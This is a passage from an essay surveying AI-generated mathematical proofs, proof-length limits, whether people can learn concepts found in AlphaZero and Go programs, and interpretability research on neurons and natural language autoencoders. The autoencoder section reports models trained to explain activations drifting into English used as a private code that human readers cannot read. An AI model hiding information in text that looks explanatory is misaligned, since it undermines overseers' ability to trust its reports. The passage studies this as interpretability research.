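Tao's ranking shows that a proof made with heavy use of AI can still be readable. In the Navier–Stokes case, the authors found an approximate solution by computer and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Experts already expected this route to work, so readers knew roughly what to look for. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, reports that people also digested an AI result from May 2026, which disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. A disproof is often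 easier to digest because it can rest on a single construction that people can study.

Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages long. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the manuscript. Number 10 quotes Conrad as saying that it is "undergoing major revision" and that experts cannot yet judge whether the method succeeds. Number theorists therefore have one proof that is certainly correct but that they cannot yet explain, and a readable manuscript that may not be a proof.

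Publishing a readable paper alongside a formal proof does not always solve this problem. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of an earlier Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI had announced with both a paper and a formal proof. The three researchers found that the formal proof did not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the computer's check establishes the theorem but does not show that the written argument is correct.

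### Whether an unread proof is worth having

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians should not treat formal correctness as the ideal. They argue that for most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and they could then pass those ideas on. Readers of such a proof also don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, since in principle each of them can check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither.

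The geometer William Thurston took a similar view of the purpose of mathematics in 1994, when he wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). He compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes and thinking this was progress.

Others are content to know that a theorem is true before they understand why. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available and expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Cutts (2026) says in *AI is turning math into a science* that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is now separating the two. In this comparison, the Lean proof is something like a new image of the sky, which astronomers would be glad to have before they could explain it. The mathematician Daniel Litt has imagined a library of every possible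 proof, and thinks mathematicians who found it would be thrilled and would start trying to understand the books.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that nobody can check the whole Lean proof alone and unaided. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, and can verify any single step by hand, so believing the proof does not require trusting Claude and is not like writing "Simon says". People do have to trust that several separately written programs do not all make the same mistake, which is probably safer than trusting the referees of a 940-page manuscript.

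Calling the proof an empty triumph is too harsh, because the result is also useful before anyone understands it. Euler and Gauss found 65 whole numbers, the largest being 1,848, that do not equal ab + bc + ca for any three different positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. (The number 11 is not on the list, because 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 11.) In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that the list is complete if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians therefore now know that there is no 66th number, and they can see this without knowing about theta lifts.

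A formal proof can also help people understand a result sooner. Sernau's group could rewrite 17 million lines in a few days because the checkers would show whether each new version still proved the same theorem. Someone simplifying a long proof on paper constantly risks breaking it. This is a reason to expect that understanding will follow in this case, but not a guarantee. If AI systems keep producing theorems faster than people can understand them, most of the results may remain checked but not understood, especially if mathematicians get more credit for proving new theorems than for explaining existing ones.

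### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Mathematicians can turn a checked proof into one that people understand only if the statement has a proof short enough for people to take in. A theorem from the 1930s implies that some statements have no such proof.

Fix a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and suppose that they are consistent. Suppose also that some computable function *f* puts a limit on proofs, so that every provable statement of *n* symbols has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. A program could then find out whether any statement is provable:

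1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate *f*(*n*).
2. Write out every possible string of up to *f*(*n*) symbols.
3. Check each string to see whether it is a proof of the statement, which is a mechanical task.
4. If one of them is, answer yes. Otherwise answer no, since any proof would have to be on the list.

If some computable function of a statement's length, *n*, limited the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether the statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. This would take absurdly long, but it would always finish with the right answer. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement, so there is no such function. For any computable limit, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of *n*, infinitely many theorems have no proof that short. If there were only finitely many,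 a program could store the answers for those and check the rest.

Some simple theories are exempt. *The Mathematician at the Wall* gives the example of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every statement. Even there, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that some short theorems have only extremely long proofs.

This limit would stop any finite mind, since it comes from the axioms and not from human brains. But it doesn't put the Riemann hypothesis, or any other particular theorem, out of reach, because the result concerns how proof lengths grow over infinitely many statements. Any single theorem fits within *some* computable limit, since one can choose a limit larger than its existing proof. To show that the Riemann hypothesis has no proof shorter than 1,000 pages, someone would have to rule out every text up to that length, and with 3,000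 characters to a page there are about 10⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them. The known proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so the length of a first proof is poor evidence of the length of the shortest. The 633 maps and the 200 terabytes are poor evidence for the same reason.

Logicians can construct theorems that have no short proof. Kurt Gödel's methods allow a statement to refer to itself, as in "No proof of this statement from the standard axioms has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms can be trusted, the statement is true. It is also provable, because one could in principle list all the shorter texts and confirm that none is a proof. But no proof could fit in the observable universe, which has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

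Yet the last paragraph explains why the statement is true. The explanation is short because it assumes that the axioms prove no falsehoods, which does not follow from the axioms. The logician Harvey Friedman has found less artificial examples, about sequences of branching diagrams, where every proof from weak axioms is too long to write down but stronger axioms allow proofs of ordinary length. So when even the shortest proof is enormous, the reason may be only that people need stronger axioms. They can never find axioms that are good enough for everything, though, because the argument about *f*(*n*) also applies to any stronger set whose proofs a computer can check.

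## Whether people can learn concepts that machines discovered

The machine-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to follow, but mathematicians already knew every concept in the theorem it proves. An AI system might also use a concept that no person has had. If Fodor and Chomsky are right that human minds can form only certain concepts, capable AI systems are a good place to look for others, because they don't have human brains. Researchers can look inside these systems and try to teach people what they find.

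### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a convenient test because players have written down their ideas for centuries and programs now play far better than people. AlphaZero is especially useful because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be decoded from its activations, so people and the program arrived at some of the same ideas independently.

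Human and machine concepts may overlap only partly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength and detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts less familiar to people. But they are also closer to the choice of a move, so they may just drop information that the network no longer needs.

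Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let **z**⁺ₜ be the network's activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and **z**⁻ₜ its activations at the same point in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of numbers **v** such that, at every step,

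**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the activations were (3, 1, 5) in AlphaZero's preferred line and (3, 4, 2) in the rejected one, **v** = (0, 0, 1) would give them scores of 5 and 2. So **v** stands for something the preferred line has more of than the rejected one. Many choices of **v** satisfy the inequalities, and Schut and colleagues took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of its entries zero.

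This produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

- **Late learning.** They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.
- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
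- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each **v** from patterns of activity that arise when the network processes AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns that arise when it processes human games. They kept **v** only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive the last two steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts without being told what they were. Each attempted about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

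| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a black pawn moved to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour weakens Black's king by making the pawn move, though it looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

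The evidence that the grandmasters learned something is fairly good but not overwhelming. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had made no difference, rises and falls would be equally likely, and at least eight rises among the ten changes would happen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, which could have ruled this out.

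Because the teachability filter was meant to find concepts worth teaching, the experiment could show that people can learn some new machine concepts but not that they can learn all of them. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and these might have included some that no person could learn. But that figure isn't evidence of a human limit, because the student used in the filter was another version of AlphaZero. Scores also fell on two of the concepts taught to people, but this could be due to chance. With four puzzles each time, a player with an even chance of solving each one would do worse on the second attempt 36% of the time.

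It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, and said it was not obvious what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The grandmasters seem to have got a feel for something that nobody can state, whereas people can state the theory of the tesseract but cannot picture one.

### What Go players learned

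Go players have been learning from machines for much longer and in much larger numbers. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo calculated that a person would play its most famous move about once in 10,000 times, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a program developed after AlphaGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the moves that departed from known sequences scored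 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

A natural experiment suggests that access to the new programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports that players in the Korean Army, who could not use them, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

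Shin and colleagues found evidence that the professionals had not just memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's first choice, and those moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help. They had evidently learned something general, though it could be a set of good habits whose reasons they do not know.

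People still cannot compete with the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, and reports that no human has passed 3,900. A player rated 3,900 would expect to beat it in about one game in 1,600. But much of the program's advantage comes from searching ahead. When David Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo Zero, made it choose moves without doing so, its rating was only 3,055. The gap in strength is therefore poor evidence that the program has concepts people cannot form.

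### Concepts with no human counterpart

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that language models may contain xeno-representations, distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern of activity, list the inputs that trigger it, and show that strengthening it changes the model's answers, but still not know what it stands for. Similarly, biologists have described the rhythm and ornamentation of sperm whale calls in detail but do not know what many of the calls communicate.

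Pierucci and colleagues' best argument is that the way researchers search neural networks favors familiar concepts. Most studies start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for a matching pattern in the network. Even methods that start without a concept usually count as successful only if someone can label what they find. We should therefore expect the known contents of neural networks to look familiar, and their familiarity tells us little about the rest.

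They also offer a counting argument. A property of a network's internal state can be treated as the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are more sets of states than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, but that still allows 2ᴺ properties, and almost all of them would take far too long to describe.

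The same is true of a pebble on a floor with a million tiles. Each set of tiles defines a property of the pebble's position, such as being next to a wall. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such sets, and nearly all of them take about a million bits to describe, for the same reason that a record of coin tosses does. Nobody concludes from this that the pebble is beyond human understanding, because almost all of these properties are arbitrary lists of tiles, and it makes no difference whether the pebble is on a listed tile.

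The argument is even less helpful for networks. A network must calculate any distinction it uses, so its parameters already provide a finite description of that distinction. No network can therefore use a property that has no finite description. A finite description might still be too long for anyone to take in, but that is again the problem of complexity and isn't specific to human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the argument covers only possible properties, and that experiments are needed to show which ones models use.

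In the experiments they outline, researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many inputs, strengthen or remove it, and compare the effect with that of changing a random pattern by the same amount. They would confirm the effect on new data and map which other patterns lie close to the pattern. A candidate would be a pattern whose effects stay the same while every attempt to label it gives a poor or inconsistent answer.

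Pierucci and colleagues report no results from such experiments, and all their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which would be odd but easy to describe. Another is a point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a point is easy to calculate but would matter only if the model used it.

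Even a confirmed candidate would not show that people are unable to form the concept, only that they don't have it yet. Curved space-time would have met the definition of a xeno-representation in 1700. Pierucci and colleagues first describe a concept that people are incapable of representing, but later hope that people will eventually understand some of these representations.

### Translation and new words

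Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, from the philosophy of language, that complete explanations of neural networks are unattainable. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that position, and pointing does not settle which one is meant. Demichelis thinks people who try to interpret a network face the same uncertainty.

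One of Demichelis's examples suggests that the uncertainty is manageable. An image classifier had learned to label an animal a wolf when the picture contained snow, because all its training photographs of wolves did. People discovered this and could explain it in a sentence. They also have an advantage over Quine's linguist, since they can remove the snow from a photograph and run the network again. Some ambiguity may always remain, but two people who speak the same language can teach each other things despite the ambiguity that remains between them.

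In a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share. A useful word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. Chess players, for example, use the word "zugzwang" for a position in which every available move makes things worse, and a player who knows the word can look for such positions.

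Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea by adding a word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another controlled their variety. Both words stood for human concepts, and the researchers did not attempt the harder task of teaching a person a word for a machine's concept. In later work, they asked models to define such words. Some definitions contained terms that seemed unrelated to human readers but had the same effect on a model as the new word.

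A missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. English speakers call both "blue" but can easily see the difference.

### Whether different models find the same concepts

Translation would be easier if all capable minds ended up with similar concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared picture of reality, even if the models learned from different kinds of data. One can test this by giving two models the same set of items and checking whether both represent the same ones as similar to each other.

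The evidence that models converge is mixed. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker support for overall convergence once they corrected for model size, but models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. Similarly, two maps of a city can put the same shops on the same street but place the districts differently.

Even if all models learned the same concepts, people might not be able to understand them. Two networks might learn the same distinction because it is useful for prediction, even if people lack it, just as two dogs can distinguish smells that no person can tell apart. Overlap between machine and human concepts is more relevant. Language models are weak evidence of this overlap because they learn from human writing, so AlphaZero's independent discovery of human chess ideas is a better reason for optimism.

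### Turning activity into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that seems to measure how much of a model's activity can be put into words. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations into a passage of English. Another, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from that passage alone. Any information it cannot recover may have been lost when the activations were put into words.

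*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both models first train on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The reconstructor then learns to reduce its error, and the verbaliser is rewarded for accurate reconstructions.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores the result as (*c* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*). Here *c* measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. The baseline *f* is the average match between reconstructions and unrelated activations. If *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.6, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect match.

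But a high score does not mean a person could learn the same thing from the passage. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters started the verbaliser with deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as usual, yet 99.3% of the verbaliser's statements were implausible, so the two models were in effect using English as a private code. Even when the verbaliser started with sensible guesses, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

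The passages can be useful even when they contain false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that, during training, the passages became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour even as they included more unsupported details. A different training method kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the passages could reveal, among other things, that a hint had misled a model. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but some got worse with further training.

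The reconstruction score can therefore be a misleading measure of what people can understand, because a private code makes the translation look better than it is, while a badly trained verbaliser or a passage that is too short makes it look worse. To measure the loss for people, researchers would have to replace the reconstructor with a person and test how well that person could use the passage to predict what the model will do.

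Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a different boundary, between the activity that a model can report in words and the activity it cannot. Their technique finds patterns that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output, and they call the set of these patterns the J-space. Once the pattern for "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent.

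Most of what a language model does happens outside the J-space, according to Anthropic. When researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more advanced abilities. *J-Space* describes an intervention that affected a model's ability to report and reason about a text being in Spanish, but not its ability to process Spanish.

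People may still easily understand activity that a model cannot report. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball" without being able to state the rule, but linguists have described it. Claude handles grammar and simple facts, among other things, without the J-space, and people have plenty of concepts for both. The rest of the activity outside the J-space is a reasonable place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but its size doesn't show how many there are.

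### How to recognise a concept that people cannot learn

Suppose researchers find a pattern in a network that reliably affects its behaviour, and nobody can say what the pattern stands for. Four further findings would suggest that the difficulty lies in human minds:

1. A weaker network can learn the concept from a few dozen examples, so it is not just noise or a long list of exceptions.
2. People fail to learn it from examples, diagrams, a new word or years of practice with the network, even if they start as children.
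3. The same people do learn other concepts that the weaker network found equally hard, so the teaching methods work in general.
4. Someone can explain the failure and use the explanation to predict which other concepts people will fail to learn.

The fourth finding would be the most convincing. The concept might relate ten conditions whose effects cannot be separated, when people can usually handle about four at once. Researchers could then predict that people would also fail on other concepts of this kind but succeed on equally long ones that divide into parts. Without such an explanation, it would be hard to tell a concept that people cannot learn from one that nobody has taught well. One success with a new teaching method would show that people can learn the concept, but no number of failures would rule out another method working. Steve Faloon's progress in memorising digits, for example,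 seemed to have stopped until he began to hear them as running times.

All four findings together would still not establish cognitive closure in Vlerick and Boudry's strict sense, which requires that people have no access to a concept at all. Researchers who had located the pattern could use a computer to detect it, list what sets it off and predict some of its effects. They would lack an intuitive grasp of the concept but would already have part of a theory of it. If people were completely closed to a concept, they could not describe it even this far, so nobody could identify it as an example.

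## How much of a neural network researchers can now explain

Theorems about the length of explanations still allow a good approximate description of a neural network, as long as the network has enough structure. Researchers have to examine the insides of trained networks to find out whether they have that structure. At first, they hoped for more than an approximation. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed to reverse-engineer language models, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to "human-readable source code" (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the goal as a kind of MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

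### A network that adds by turning

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes one of the best early successes. The network was very small, with a single layer and a little over 200,000 parameters. It had to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so for 100 and 50 the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised those and got the rest wrong. After much more training it got the rest right too, so it must have learned a method.

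Nanda and colleagues identified the method. The numbers from 0 to 112 can be pictured as evenly spaced around a clock face, with 0 at the top.

1. The network converts each input into a position on the face, which it stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two positions into the one that a pointer would reach by turning 100 steps and then 50 more. The pointer passes the top once and stops at 37. The calculation uses a rule from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
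3. For every possible answer *c*, it works out where the pointer would be after turning back *c* steps, and gives *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle left over. The score is 1 if the pointer is exactly at the top, which happens only for the right answer.

With one clock face, 36 and 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. The network separates them more clearly by using five faces, on which a single step moves the pointer 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places respectively. A wrong answer that scores well on one face scores badly on others. If all five faces count equally, 37 scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

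To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's activity. Removing any of the five faces made its answers much worse, and removing everything else made them slightly better. The account did not explain how the neurons multiply one cosine by another, which other researchers worked out about a year later. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design can learn a different method for the same task.

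So training can produce a method that people can recognise and that fits on a page. But this task had a one-line rule, and the researchers already knew the trigonometry. Nobody can count on either advantage with a language model. Even a tiny network can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

### Why neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts

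Researchers first tried to explain larger networks by asking what each neuron responds to, with discouraging results. One neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret, based on two 2023 results described in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic rated how well people could interpret the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. OpenAI used one language model to explain another's neurons and could interpret about 1.7% of them, even by its most generous measure.

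The leading explanation was superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. A network with two neurons could represent three concepts like this:

| What is in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| A car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
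| Snow | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars, but the next layer can distinguish them by using both neurons. To detect a cat, it multiplies the two activations by 0.87 and 0.5 and adds the results, which gives about 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or snow. The scheme fails when several things appear together. If all three are in one picture, both neurons are at zero and the information is lost. But if each appears independently in one picture in a hundred, two or more will coincide in only about three pictures in ten thousand. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can therefore pack its concepts tightly with little loss of information if each is rarely active.

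The primer describes two responses to superposition. Researchers can design networks that are less prone to it, or they can extract the overlapping patterns from ordinary networks. Most chose the second, and sparse autoencoders became the usual tool. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to extract thousands of features from a one-layer language model. Most of these features were much easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

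But an autoencoder only approximates the activity it was trained on. To see how much it misses, researchers replace the real activity with the autoencoder's output and measure how much the network's loss, or prediction error, rises. When Bricken and colleagues did this, the loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had deleted the neurons' activity altogether. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its output replaced the real activity at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

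Larger autoencoders do better, but Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the remaining error shows no sign of going away. The company's team, which spent much of 2024 on these tools, had expected a detector built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. The features were more helpful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model has learned any facts about the person or thing it is asked about.

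Researchers also risk finding features that mean nothing. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, deliberately run without correcting for the large number of statistical tests, picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise give plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something, unless the same method finds much less in an untrained network.

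### The case that networks were legible all along

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped gather the original evidence for superposition and now believes the field misread it. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that flaws in InceptionV1's design made its neurons hard to interpret, and that weak tools for looking inside the network made the problem worse. Engineers have since changed the design of such networks to help their deeper layers learn. Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with these changes, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer of the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

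Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have squeezed more unrelated things into each neuron. The result is good evidence that superposition didn't cause the trouble in that network, though it comes from one family of image classifiers.

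Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls them its two poles. Early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, found that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of what had looked like arbitrary mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses that grow out of its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

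Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on several choices. One is how much weak activity to count. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, and a strict judge could call those extra jobs. Counting poles separately also raises the figure. A neuron that was positive for recipes and negative for legal documents would count as two clean poles, although most people would say it mixes two unrelated things. If the two poles of a neuron are independent and 90% of poles have one job, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

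An explanation that makes sense only in hindsight falls short of understanding. People who know one neuron's history can see why it detects both "diy" and "do it yourself", but someone who knew only that it had started with "iy" would not have predicted this.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues did test predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each one they studied. They then checked what an AI model could do with the descriptions:

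| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text | 95% correct |
| Estimate the neuron's activity word by word, where it fires strongly | The estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write a passage that makes the neuron fire | It fired more strongly than on anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado, which hardly any random passages mention, so even a vague description such as "American states" might do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The third result is the most convincing, because the model had to use the description to construct a case that nobody had recorded.

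These findings apply mainly to neurons that are firing strongly. Tigges and colleagues found that deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied would raise the loss by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron contributes to the model's performance mostly when it fires strongly, which is also when the descriptions fit best. Still, a 2.9% rise is not trivial. By a rule of thumb from 2020, a language model's loss is roughly proportional to its training computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so the rise would be like training the model with a little over half the computing power. That is a much smaller setback than the autoencoder caused in GPT-4, although the models and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

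In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, or 38% of the total, and the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the three other families, though in one of them by only 40%. These results show that a complete account of how a model processes one token involves more neurons as the model grows, but not that any individual neuron is hard to describe.

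Researchers at Anthropic came to a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the Gospels. Its effect on the output explains this seemingly arbitrary combination, because in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The software is called John the Ripper, and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention the name.

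Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could have ten unrelated uses in ten kinds of text and never be counted among these cases, as long as it never served two uses at once. Both studies conclude, however, that earlier researchers were too pessimistic. Shone and Dunlap also found that models usually store a fact across many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to it.

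In a second part of the study, *Using Neurons For Safety Applications*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. That is a respectable result for a method that needs no training, but it suggests that the descriptions miss something the classifier can pick up.

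### Which texts the researchers tried

How simple a neuron looks depends on the text researchers choose to run through the model. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to stand for one thing in one collection of text and something quite different in another. testingthewaters raises this objection to Goodfire's work. Researchers originally studied networks to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so ordinary text is the least informative place to test an explanation.

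testingthewaters would like to see the neurons tested on several stranger kinds of input:

- patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself, such as a series of observations of a randomly generated system;
- random words strung together;
- "glitch tokens", rare strings that make some models behave oddly;
- the instructions that companies write for their models, which training emphasises heavily;
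- prompts that people design to get round a model's safety training.

The post also suggests that any explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. Many neuron descriptions could fail this standard. For example, if a prompt is about Colorado, learning that the Colorado neuron fired adds very little.

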